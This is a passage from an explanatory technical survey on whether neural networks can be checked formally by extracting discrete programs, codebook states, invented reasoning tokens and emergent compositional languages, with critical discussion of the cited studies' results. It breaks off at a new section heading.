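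Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained neural networks on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 1,600. The networks were right on every test graph for six algorithms, and a single network could learn all six. They state that the design lets them prove the learned algorithms correct for any test data.

The proof shows that the network carries out the steps of an algorithm that people already knew. The networks with perfect scores were trained on the correct state of every node and edge after every step, not just the final answer, so the researchers had chosen the states and their meanings before training began. In the experiments, the network also ran for as many steps as the original algorithm takes on the same graph, instead of computing when to stop.

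This supervision makes states easier to interpret, because a state such as "already visited" gets its meaning from the training data and nobody has to guess its label afterwards. But someone has to write down the correct intermediate states, and a person who can do that could usually write the program as well.

### When a proof about the program covers the network

In Breakout, a player who has cleared the first board must press the fire button to continue. Koul and colleagues' original network did this and scored 773 points. The version with the bottleneck never pressed fire at that stage and scored at most 423, because the situation was rare in the data and the bottleneck reproduced it poorly. A model checker could validly prove that the extracted machine never presses fire after clearing a board, but the original network does press it. This difference in behavior is the equivalence gap.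 A proof about an extracted machine or program applies to the network only if the two behave the same on every input that the specification covers.

Even a small difference between a network and the program extracted from it can matter. Michaud and colleagues translated their extracted addition program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two 10-bit numbers correctly. That proof covers only the program, and their evidence about the network is that it answered all 65,536 examples in a test batch correctly. If the batch was a random sample, the network could still plausibly be wrong on about 1 pair in 22,000, or up to 48 of the 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possible pairs.

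In this case, running the network on all million pairs would easily close the gap. For longer numbers, a verifier could work one step at a time. It would draw a region around each of the four clusters in the network's memory, then prove that from any point in a region, each of the four possible pairs of digits takes the network to the region the program predicts, and that the output rounds to the right digit. These 16 small proofs, together with a check of the starting state, would cover numbers of any length. The verifier could attempt them with the tools for continuous networks described in the previous section. But the proofs need clean clusters, and many of the networks that MIPS could not convert did not have them.

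With the Discrete Transformer, the extracted program could differ from the network in more places. An attention head counts as copying from one position back if it does so in a large enough share of the examples, and an MLP's formula only has to fit the recorded inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their programs "approximate" the network. In tests, the programs match the network's outputs very closely on most tasks, but this does not prove that they are equivalent.

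Matching outputs would not show that a program takes the same steps as the network, either. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to simulate a weight on a spring. A network usually learns to calculate each position *y* from the previous two and the current input *x*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

When the researchers hid the two most recent positions, the network learned a different rule:

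$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so the two programs always give the same output. Either can be used to check a specification about positions. Checking a specification about how the network reasons requires the program that matches the network's own steps, and comparing outputs cannot identify which one does.

Two approaches avoid the gap. One is to make the conversion exact, as in Transformer Programs, where every part of the network corresponds to a piece of code. A proof about the code then applies to the network, provided that the proof also accounts for rounding in any remaining arithmetic. The other is to deploy the extracted machine and discard the network, as Carr and colleagues do. Their final product is the controller that passed the check, so it doesn't matter how closely it resembles the network that helped produce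 it.

| Method | How researchers obtain the machine or program | What a proof about it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized bottleneck for games | They record the states the network visits | The recorded machine |
| Verified controllers | They record the states, then deploy the machine | The deployed controller, in the modelled environment |
| MIPS | They cluster memory vectors and fit formulas | The program |
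| Transformer Programs | They translate each part by a fixed procedure | The network |
| Discrete Transformer | They match patterns, fit formulas and drop small terms | The program |
| Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning | They restrict states and messages before training | The network's steps, for any graph |

Deploying the extracted version means accepting any loss in performance. The score didn't drop in Pong, but in Space Invaders it fell from 1,820 to 1,430 at best. On the small navigation problems with a known near-optimal solution, the controllers of Carr and colleagues took routes that were 0.7% to 10% worse than that solution. Losses of this size may be acceptable in exchange for a guarantee. Distilling whole AI systems into verified code, which a later section discusses, would mean accepting a similar loss on much harder tasks.

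### Small problems with exact descriptions

All of these successes involve few variables. None of the 32 tasks that MIPS solved needed a memory of more than seven numbers, and the verified controllers had at most 16 nodes. But MIPS failed to extract a program from the network for addition in base 3, even though that network had a memory of only two numbers, the same as the one for binary addition.

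In most cases, the researchers also already knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, and gave the search extra operations for tasks that needed them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supplied the algorithm's intermediate states. Testing an extraction method this way is sensible because researchers can compare the result with the known rule, but it provides little evidence about networks that have learned something nobody can write down.

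The controllers are a partial exception. Carr and colleagues did not know in advance how a good controller would use its memory, and on the larger problems the extracted controllers outperformed controllers with hand-designed memory. But the researchers had a complete model of the environment, in which "obstacle" and "target" were already precisely defined.

The program that finds names in news articles has neither kind of description. It is ordinary Python, and a proof about it would also hold for the network it came from. A verifier could prove, for example, that changing a certain word never changes the output. But nobody can specify exactly which words name an organization, just as nobody can specify which pixels show a pedestrian.

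## Discrete codes inside language models

A language model might be easier to check if its internal states came from a list that people could go through. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tried this by inserting such lists, called codebooks, into trained transformers and continuing to train them on the original task.

Each codebook compares the incoming vector with its codes by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. It then replaces the vector with the sum of the *k* most similar codes. Suppose a component outputs (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook holds (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The similarities are 0.98, 0.84 and 0.22, so the network continues with (1, 0) if *k* = 1 and with (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1) if *k* = 2.

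The codebooks apply to the outputs of attention heads and, in some versions, MLPs. The model adds these outputs to the residual stream, which has no codebook. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLPs can still add any vector to the stream. Putting codebooks on both makes the number of possible sums finite, but still very large. One four-layer model had 20 codebooks, and the codes that appeared on its evaluation data could in principle combine in about 10<sup>50</sup> ways. The next layer takes the sum as an ordinary vector, so a checker still has to account for a continuous computation between one set of codes and the next.

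### A test language with 100 states

To find out what the codes stand for, Tamkin and colleagues trained a network on a language whose hidden structure they knew. They generated the training texts with a finite-state machine that has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each with ten randomly chosen successors. A run through states 18, 00 and 39 becomes the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, so the network has to learn which digits belong together and which states can follow each state.

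They then examined a model that uses one code per codebook. In the last three of its four MLPs, some codes were active on the second digit of a particular state. Code 2543 in one layer, for example, was active on the 0 in 40. Other codes were active on a combination of a state and the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such combinations, and each MLP layer has only 128 neurons, too few for each combination to have its own.

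When a state code was active, the right state was present 97.1% of the time on average, a measure called precision. The researchers compared each code with the neuron that best detected the same state, setting the neuron's threshold so that it caught the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. These neurons had an average precision of 70.5%.

They also tested whether the codes affect the network's predictions. Suppose the network has just read 40, and they replace the codes for 40 with those for 18 before running the rest of the network. If the codes do what their labels suggest, the network should now predict the states that follow 18. Over 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLPs moved the predictions most of the way toward those for the new state, and swapping the codes for a state plus a digit made them almost identical. Changing a single MLP layer,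 or all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The network apparently stores the state in several layers, so a proof about the code in one layer would not establish what the network predicts.

Also, not every code can be labeled as simply as "code 2543 means state 40." Several states sometimes share a code, especially in later layers, and these states tend to have similar successors. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the later layers are moving from identifying the state to predicting the next digit, so a code in those layers might stand for a set of likely continuations rather than a state. The researchers could find no pattern in some codes.

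### Whether the codes relabel the old computation

One comparison counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' view, that codes only relabel the same computation. The original model produced valid transitions 96.77% of the time, and the model retrained with codebooks on the attention heads alone did so 96.39% of the time. The rate was only 58.48% when the researchers froze the original weights and trained just the codebooks, and 43.44% when they trained the codebooks merely to reproduce the original vectors. The network's computation evidently had to change to work with the codes. The codes therefore describe a new network, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, and a finding about them doesn't automatically apply to the original.

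A subtler worry is that the network could spread its information over many codes, just as it previously spread it over many neurons. How far it can do so depends on how much information a codebook lets through. If a codebook holds *C* codes and *k* of them are active, the maximum number of bits is

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

where the bracket stands for the number of ways to choose *k* codes from *C*, ignoring order. Choosing one code from 10,000 gives 13.3 bits. Tamkin and colleagues round this up to 14, and list 91 bits for eight codes from 10,000 and 804 bits for 100. The same formula gives the capacities of the models they trained on the test language:

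| Codebooks on | Codes active | Maximum bits per codebook | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads only | 1 of 2,000 | 11 | 96.39% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 of 10,000 | 13 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 of 2,000 | 39 | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 of 20,000 | 184 | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 of 20,000 | about 1,110 | 95.82% |

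These capacities are upper bounds, because they assume that the network uses every combination of codes equally often. Choosing 128 codes from 20,000, as in the last row, may restrict the test-language model less than rounding each number to eight bits would. The model's vectors have only 128 numbers, so they would carry 1,024 bits after rounding. Tamkin and colleagues describe codebooks as tight bottlenecks that transmit much less than a vector with four bits per number, but the example for which this is true is a larger vector of 1,024 numbers, which would carry 4,096 bits.

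The clean state codes come from the model in the third row, which makes an invalid transition more than a third of the time. The model in the last row nearly matches the original, but each of its states is a sum of 128 codes. If each code appears in many different sums, this is again a distributed representation, with codes in place of neurons. The table is consistent with the relabelling worry but doesn't establish it, because the researchers did not report the same search for state codes in the last model.

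The table also does not show that 13 bits were too few. Identifying one of 100 states takes only 6.6 bits, and identifying one of the 686 combinations of state and digit takes 9.4. The one-code model also left most of its capacity unused. In its last MLP, only 247 of the 10,000 codes were ever active on the evaluation data. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the difficulty of training through 20 discrete choices. If so, a better training method could produce a model that is both accurate and clean.

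### Codes in models of English

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes active in each attention codebook, it predicted the next token correctly 46.68% of the time. Without codebooks, the same model reached 50.52% and a model with 160 million parameters reached 46.75%. So the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by 60%, even though its MLPs remained unrestricted. With 64 codes active, accuracy rose to 48.44%.

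Some codes in this model had clear patterns. One was active on months after a preposition, another on names starting with B, and another on units of area. The researchers wrote search patterns for a set of such features and found that the codes detected them with over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. However, they had first selected codes that seemed easy to interpret, which they admit may slightly favour the codes in this comparison. They could not interpret many of the codes in the larger model. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores information about a word at nearby positions.

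The researchers could also steer the text by activating codes. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage, since these probably tracked its topic, and switched them on while the model generated text. With the football codes in one of the eight places in each codebook, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%. With copies of a football code in all eight places, it rose to 95%. For films, the corresponding shares were 27.5%, 42.5% and 90%. The researchers counted mentions with a simple word search, so the word "league" could count as a mention of football.

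These experiments show that individual codes influence the output, but not how codes combine. Tamkin and colleagues note that codes 1 and 2 together could stand for happiness while codes 1 and 3 together stand for cars. Code 1 would then have no meaning of its own, and a checker would need a separate rule for each combination. The researchers think this is unlikely because the network picks codes simply by similarity, but they also report that some codes stand for several features at once.

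*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) sorts a language model's vectors into clusters of related tokens, with one code per cluster. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict codes as well as words. It averages the vectors of several neighbouring tokens into a "concept", cuts this vector into segments and matches each segment to a code in that segment's own small codebook. For example, eight segments with 64 codes each would allow 64<sup>8</sup> (about 280 trillion) combinations.

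Each segment is a slice of a vector, and nothing in the method requires it to have a meaning of its own, so the segments may not work like the reusable parts of a language. The codes also aren't a bottleneck for the model's reasoning, because the layers that predict the next concept read the earlier concepts as continuous vectors. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's successor, which predicts weighted combinations of codes and has extra connections that carry information between its modules.

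### Reasoning in invented tokens

Another line of work puts the discrete states in the model's output. Many language models answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, but this can take thousands of tokens. Several groups have trained models to reason in a short sequence of special tokens instead. These tokens resemble a symbolic language more than the codes inside a layer do, because the model produces them in order and anyone can record them.

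In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) obtained such tokens by compressing written reasoning. They trained an encoder to turn each stretch of 16 text tokens into one of 1,024 codes, and a decoder to turn the codes back into text. They then replaced the beginning of each written solution with codes, left the rest as text, and trained language models on the mixture. They randomly varied the number of tokens replaced between examples, which helped the models get used to the codes.

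In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also base their method on compression. They render the written reasoning as an image and process it with a network designed to read text in images. They match the resulting vectors to a codebook of 10,000 codes and train a decoder to recover the text. They then train a language model in three stages to produce the codes. First, they fit the codes to the model's existing vocabulary. Next, they train the model on examples containing a question, codes and an answer. Finally, they let the model generate its own codes and reward it for correct answers.

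In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens that initially meant nothing, rather than compressing text into codes. They first trained the model with a random sequence of these tokens placed between the written reasoning and the answer. The new tokens could draw on the written reasoning but the answer could not, so anything the answer took from the reasoning had to pass through their positions. The model then learned to produce such sequences from the question alone. After three rounds of this process, they used reinforcement learning to favour sequences that led to good answers.

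The following table compares each method with training on ordinary written reasoning. Su et al. and Ramji et al. count all the tokens in a response, while Chang et al. count only the reasoning tokens.

| Work | Model and test | Accuracy: invented tokens | Accuracy: written reasoning | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, seven sets of maths problems | 37.9% | 33.4% | 514 instead of 579 |
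| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B, grade-school maths problems | 63.3% | 81.2% | 6.5 instead of 127 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, competition maths problems | 54.0% | 69.4% | 30 instead of 311 |
| Ramji and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, competition maths problems | 90.8% | 92.6% | 144 instead of 1,671 |

Only Su and colleagues improved on written reasoning in these comparisons, but their models still did most of their reasoning in text. When the researchers replaced all the text with codes, average accuracy fell to 15.0%. About two fifths of the average gain in the table also comes from four more correct answers on a 30-question exam.

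Ramji and colleagues report the most impressive results for reasoning without words. Their model scored 82.4% without the extra training. It scored 78.6% when given a single repeated "pause" token to think with, so extra positions to compute in do not by themselves explain the gain.

### What the invented tokens mean

Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns, and respond that their decoder can turn the codes into readable text. But the decoder also receives a summary of the question, so the same code can decode to different text in different problems, and a checker could not rely on it to have the same meaning each time. Each code comes from a list of 1,024, so it carries at most 10 bits, less than one bit for each text token it replaces.

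Sample outputs from Su and colleagues suggest that some codes stand for very little. In a problem about a man saving for a bike, the model produced one code and then continued in English with "need to calculate how much more money he needs". The code seems to replace a stock opening, and all the arithmetic is in the text. When Su and colleagues compared attention weights on two questions, the model trained with codes gave more weight to numbers and to words that imply an operation, such as "earns". This comparison describes how the model processes the question but doesn't show what any code means.

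Chang and colleagues test the meaning of the model's codes more directly by decoding them. In one problem, a man runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model must find his weekly total in metres. The decoded reasoning multiplies 3 by 60 to get "180 miles in a sprint", then multiplies by 3 to get the correct final answer, 540. In another problem, the decoded text changes Eliza to Ethan and her overtime to "extra comic pays". Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic is still correct. But a checker that went through the decoded steps would have to reject them, because the problem gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres, not 180 miles.

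One likely reason for the errors is that the codes carry too little information. An average of 6.5 codes from a list of 10,000 can carry at most about 86 bits, and the decoder doesn't see the question, so it may have to guess the names and units. The decoder is also a separate network, and the researchers blocked its training signal from reaching the language model so that it wouldn't interfere. Its text is therefore a translation of the codes and may not match how the language model uses them. In the last stage of training, the decoder stayed fixed while the language model continued to change.

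They did add a reward to keep the two consistent. Another language model reads the question and the decoded reasoning, and the reward depends on whether that model gets the right answer. Without this reward, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell from 63.3% to 59.6%. But a reader who knows the question can often reach the right answer despite a faulty explanation, so the reward can't ensure that each step is valid.

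Without a decoder, Ramji and colleagues looked for signs of language in the token sequences themselves. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, roughly like words in English. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8% when they shuffled the tokens before the model answered, and to 84.6% when they cut the sequence off after 32 tokens. They call the shuffling result "compelling evidence of learned compositional behavior".

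If shuffling a model's discrete tokens lowers its accuracy, that is good evidence that their order matters, but it doesn't show that they have compositional structure. Shuffling the digits of a phone number also makes it useless, even though the digits don't stand for parts of the person it reaches. Shuffled sequences also differ from anything the model saw in training, which could lower accuracy whatever the tokens mean. A better test would be to replace one token with another in many different problems and see whether the answers change in the same way each time.

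The answer also depends on more than the tokens, because attention can draw on the continuous vectors at their positions. In the first round of training, for example, the tokens were random and contained no information about the written reasoning, so all the information about it that reached the answer came through the continuous vectors. In normal use, the written reasoning is absent and the model chooses its own tokens, but the same token can still have very different vectors at its position, depending on the question and the tokens before it.

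None of these three systems has a grammar in a useful sense. Ramji and colleagues let the model write at most 128 tokens, all drawn from the set of 64, before forcing an end marker. The tokens can come in any order, so these limits don't separate well-formed steps from meaningless ones. Chang and colleagues reward the model for putting the markers around its codes and its answer in the right places, but this doesn't constrain what goes between the markers. None of the three papers gives a rule of inference, such as "code 12 may follow codes 5 and 9", so the reasoning can't be formally checked.

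### Examples, interventions and proofs

Claims about what a code means can rest on three kinds of evidence. Researchers can gather examples, by collecting the inputs that activate the code or by decoding it into text, and look for a pattern. They can intervene by changing the code and observing what happens. Or they can formally prove a statement about the code.

| Work | Examples | Interventions | Proofs |
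|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Inputs that activate each code | Swapping state codes, activating topic codes | None |
| Su and colleagues | Sample outputs | None | None |
| Chang and colleagues | Decoded reasoning | None on individual codes | None |
| Ramji and colleagues | Token frequencies | Shuffling and cutting off whole sequences | None |

Examples of plausibly decoded tokens are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show that the model uses those tokens, because a model may produce an internal state and then ignore it. This happens in some models that reason about images with continuous vectors. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced these vectors with uninformative ones in four systems, and in each system at least one kind of replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*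 (2026) found much the same, even when every vector in every problem was identical. Discrete tokens may behave differently, and the shuffling result suggests that Ramji and colleagues' tokens do have some effect.

Interventions address this problem, but only for the cases researchers try. The swaps in the test language covered 500 transitions, and the results are averages, so the code for 40 could still have some other effect in some context.

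A formal check can be applied to the output instead. *Latent-Implicit Thinking with Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Outputs for Biomedical Discovery* describes a system that reasons in continuous vectors and then extracts a graph of causes and effects from them. A verifier checks this graph against axioms of the field. On 50 scientific tasks, the results satisfied 93% of the constraints, compared with 63% without the verifier, and the system used 45 tokens where written reasoning took 319. The check did not require discrete internal states. But the verifier does not examine the reasoning that produced the graph, which may be faulty even if the graph satisfies every axiom.

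The test language would be a good place to attempt a proof about a code, because labels have exact meanings there. For example, a verifier could try to prove that code 2543 is active only on the second digit of state 40. It could not try every input, since there are 10<sup>65</sup> valid texts of 64 states, so it would have to reason about the weights. The average precision of 97.1% shows that statements of this kind are false for some of the state codes. Even for a code with no known exceptions, the verifier would have to follow the continuous residual stream through attention layers and MLPs. This would require tools for continuous networks, which in the 2026 competition were tested on transformers of only two or three layers.

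## Whether discrete codes become compositional

It is hard to tell why some codes in a language model have clear meanings and others don't, because the model learned them from a huge and varied body of text. Researchers can separate the possible causes in smaller experiments. They give a network inputs with known attributes, such as colour and shape, force it to describe them in discrete symbols, and leave some combinations out of training. A network with reusable parts for "blue" and "circle" should be able to describe a blue circle even if it has only seen blue squares and red circles.

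### Languages that networks invent

Many of these experiments are games in which networks cooperate by exchanging symbols that mean nothing at the start. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One network, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, has to name two of its attributes, such as shape and colour, without seeing it. Each network sends one symbol in each of two rounds, and each earns a reward if the questioner gets both attributes right. The networks trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

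The networks always learned to play perfectly on the training objects, but their languages differed greatly. When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle. The questioner named both attributes of new objects correctly only 25.6% of the time.

The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for the questioner, one per attribute, and 12 for the answerer, one per value. A compositional language would need exactly these symbols, but the networks still did not develop one. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it was asking about. The answerer used its two symbols as a pair to identify one of the 16 possible answers, so its second symbol could not be interpreted without the first.

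A compositional language appeared only when the answerer had just four symbols and lost its memory after each round. Since it could not tell the two rounds apart, it had to answer each question separately. The questioner learned to send X for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answerer's symbol 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%. All the languages were equally discrete, so the improvement must have come from the smaller vocabulary and the loss of memory.

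Most of the remaining errors occurred when the questioner asked the right question and the answerer gave the wrong value. The language had reusable parts, but the network choosing the symbols still made mistakes with unfamiliar objects. A proof about the rules of the language would not cover those mistakes.

### Good answers without reusable parts

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, measured how compositional such languages are. In their game, one network describes an object with two to four attributes, and another has to reconstruct the object from the message. One of their measures, positional disentanglement, is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute:

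$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{I(s_j; a_1) - I(s_j; a_2)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here *n* is the number of positions, and *I*(*s*<sub>j</sub>; *a*) is the number of bits that the symbol in position *j* reveals about attribute *a*. For each position, *a*₁ is the attribute the symbol reveals the most about, and *a*₂ is the one it reveals the second most about. Dividing by *H*(*s*<sub>j</sub>), the total information in the symbol, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

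Suppose colour *c* and shape *s* each take a value from 0 to 4. A language that sends *c* and then *s* scores 1. Another language sends the remainders of *c* + *s* and *c* + 2*s* after division by 5. For colour 3 and shape 4, the sums are 7 and 11, so the message is "2 1". The receiver gets the shape by subtracting the first symbol from the second, which gives −1, or 4 after adding 5. Twice the first symbol minus the second gives the colour, 3. The same two formulas work for all 25 combinations, but this language scores 0 because the symbol 2 alone is compatible with every colour and every shape.

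This code, like the number 18 that stood for "John loves Mary", has parts that a reader cannot see but a procedure can recover. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a code has no structure. A checker that knew the formulas could use the structure, but nobody knows in advance whether a trained network's code has such formulas.

Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks often do well on new combinations without visibly compositional languages. They tried 141 settings, varying the object types, message length and vocabulary size. Only four settings showed a significant correlation between accuracy on new objects and any of their three measures of compositionality. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 on the positional measure. Accuracy depended much more on variety in training. Networks handled new objects better when there were more possible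 objects, even when the number of training examples stayed the same.

Reusable parts did help when they appeared. Of the languages with a positional score above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new objects. But a network can pass a test on new combinations without having such parts, so a verifier can't determine from the test alone whether they exist.

A partly compositional code can mislead, as one nearly perfect language shows. Its messages had three symbols, and the objects they described had two attributes with 100 values each. When the researchers kept the third symbol and shuffled the other two between messages, the receiver still identified the first attribute 89% of the time. When they also kept the first symbol, which was almost useless alone, accuracy rose to 100%. An engineer might reasonably label the third position "attribute 1", but a checker relying on that label would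 be wrong in about one case in nine.

The results also complicate the idea that a small vocabulary produces compositional codes. In the larger worlds, networks typically learned the game only if they had about six times as many possible messages as objects. Allowing very few messages may therefore keep networks from learning the game at all, let alone developing a code with reusable parts.

### Languages for new learners

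Human languages also have to be learnable, because each generation picks them up from a limited sample of sentences. Researchers imitate this with iterated learning, in which a language passes through a chain of learners who each see only part of it. A learner who has never seen the phrase for "blue circle" can still reconstruct it if the language has words for "blue" and "circle". According to *From Signals to Structure* (2026), Kirby and colleagues argued in 2015 that a language becomes compositional only if it is under pressure both to be learnable and to distinguish meanings.

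Pressure toward compositionality can leave common meanings unaffected. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) describes simulations in which very common meanings did not have to follow the grammar of rarer ones, much as English keeps the irregular past tense "went". If something similar happens in a network's codes, a rule that holds for most codes could fail for the most common inputs.

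Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether compositional languages are easier to learn. They froze the networks that produced the messages and trained new receivers from scratch. Receivers with the original design learned more compositional languages much faster, with a correlation of 0.87 between positional score and learning speed. For receivers with a simpler design, the correlation was 0.35. This shows that compositional languages survive transmission better, but it doesn't show that transmission creates them.

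In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) studies networks that communicate about simulated videos of balls that slide down a ramp and bounce. Each ball has one of five levels of elasticity and one of five levels of friction. A sender describes each ball with two symbols, each from a set of five, and a receiver has to decide which of two balls is more elastic and which has more friction. Kaszyński trained each sender with three receivers at once and replaced all three with untrained ones every 40 passes through the data. The codes had a positional score above 0.4 in 54% of 80 runs, compared with 20% of runs without the replacements. New learners seem to help create compositional codes, but nearly half the runs with replacements still didn't exceed that score.

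With four senders per ball, each seeing two of eight frames sampled from the video, all 80 runs produced almost perfectly compositional codes. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose from about 79% to 98.3%. Kaszyński attributes this to the division of labour, because a single sender with four symbols produced compositional codes in only 7 of 20 runs. But four senders with two symbols each transmit eight symbols in total, so the comparison doesn't rule out the longer message as the cause.

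Kaszyński also tested whether receivers use the parts separately. New receivers learned to judge whether ball A's elasticity was higher than ball B's friction, a comparison the senders had not been trained for. Blanking a symbol that mattered for this comparison lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while blanking an irrelevant one lowered it by at most 3. This is much better evidence of reusable parts than accuracy alone. However, another receiver that had to identify the level of elasticity from a single message was right 23% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, so the symbols were not simply names for levels of elasticity.

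### Separate slots instead of one long list

Standard vector quantization puts every code in a single list. Latent quantization instead gives each dimension of the vector its own short list of values. Hsu and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. They wanted disentanglement, where each dimension tracks one property of the input.

Suppose a network has to record two properties of a ball, one of them elasticity, with five levels each. A single codebook needs 25 codes, and what the decoder learns about code 7 need not apply to code 8. Two separate dimensions with five values each also allow 25 states, but they need only ten stored values. Two balls with the same elasticity can share a value, so the decoder can reuse what it has learned about that value. For ten properties with ten levels each, a single codebook would need ten billion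 codes, while separate dimensions would need 100 values.

Separate lists also make the coordinates less arbitrary than those of a transformer's residual stream, which an engineer can rotate freely. Rotating a grid of allowed values usually moves its points off the grid, so the network can't spread a property over several dimensions by rotation. It can still mix properties in other ways, as in the code that used remainders, which also fits on the grid.

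In Kaszyński's experiment, senders that used one symbol from a set of 25 reached 71.2% accuracy on unseen combinations. Senders that used two symbols, each from a set of five, averaged 79.3% in the runs that produced compositional codes and 75.9% in the others. Both designs allow 25 messages, so the gain came from dividing the message into slots rather than from sending more information. Slots make compositional codes possible but don't guarantee them. In 37 of the 80 runs, both symbols carried information about both properties.

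Whether codes become compositional also depends on the task. When Kaszyński used photographs and asked the receiver to identify an object's category, the networks memorized a code for each category. On new categories, the networks were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Teaching the parts first

A single long codebook can also produce reusable parts if training introduces them one at a time. *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) first shows a sender several objects that share exactly one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. The sender averages their vectors and matches the result to codes, and the receiver has to pick out objects that share the concept. Since the objects share only "blue", the easiest solution is to give "blue" its own code. In the next stage, the sender describes single objects or groups with several codes at once, such as those for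 "blue" and "triangle".

In one test, the objects had five attributes with ten possible values each. Networks that went through both stages identified new combinations with 100% accuracy, and each of the 50 codes matched one concept. Networks did equally well without further training on combinations. Networks with the same kind of codebook that started with full descriptions were only 25% accurate. On images of coloured shapes, the corresponding figures were 99% and 26%. The researchers conclude that discretization alone is not enough to produce compositional codes.

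They also encoded the same kind of objects as QR codes, in which no visible part stands for a single attribute. Networks trained directly on full descriptions now reached 98% accuracy even though their codes matched the underlying concepts poorly, so high accuracy again did not require reusable parts.

This method relies on people knowing the concepts in advance. Carmeli and colleagues sorted the training objects by concept, gave the codebook one entry per concept and set the message length to the number of concepts in a description. They had already chosen useful categories such as "blue", so the networks only had to learn which code would stand for each one.

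### A vocabulary of operations

A code with reusable parts is of little use if the network receiving it treats each message as a whole. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that receivers in standard signalling models do this even when the messages are compositional. If such a receiver forgets one message, it can also lose information about others. The paper solves this problem with receivers that process each part of a message separately.

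*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to programs with its Neural Language Interpreter. The system receives examples of an unknown operation on lists, such as moving every item one place to the left. An encoder turns the examples into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512 that start with no meaning. An executor then applies the tokens to a new list one at a time, using the same network at every step. Training penalizes the use of many different tokens, which encourages the system to reuse tokens.

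As in logic gate networks, each choice begins as a blend of options and narrows toward one during training. After training, the system can search for a better program by starting from the encoder's guess and many random variations of it, then adjusting each one by gradient descent until the program reproduces the examples.

Macfarlane and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of new problem. In the first, it trained on shifts of one to five places and had to perform shifts of six to ten. In the second, it trained on shifts of seven to nine and had to perform shifts of one to three. In the third, it trained on single operations, such as reversing a list, and had to combine two or more. The table gives accuracy on these new problems. All the systems were nearly perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on.

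| System | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous program, with search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Discrete program read all at once, with search | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, without search | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, with search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The system built longer shifts by combining tokens for shorter ones. Token 231 came to mean a shift of one place and token 476 a shift of two, so the system wrote a shift of five as 231 476 476. For a shift of eight, which it had never seen, the search found a program with four copies of 231 and two of 476.

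A verifier could use this kind of structure. If it proved that token 231 shifts every possible list by exactly one place, the proof would cover any program made of copies of that token. But the proof would require each step to pass an exact list to the next, which the system does not guarantee. Macfarlane and colleagues leave the program found by the search as a blend, because rounding it to single tokens could change its behaviour. The intermediate lists are blends too. A verifier would have to analyse those blends, or the designers would have to round everything and test whether the system still works.

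The language is also very limited. Each step depends on a single token, so the system can't have a general "add *k*" operation that takes *k* from another token, and programs can't branch on a condition.

### Systematic behaviour from training alone

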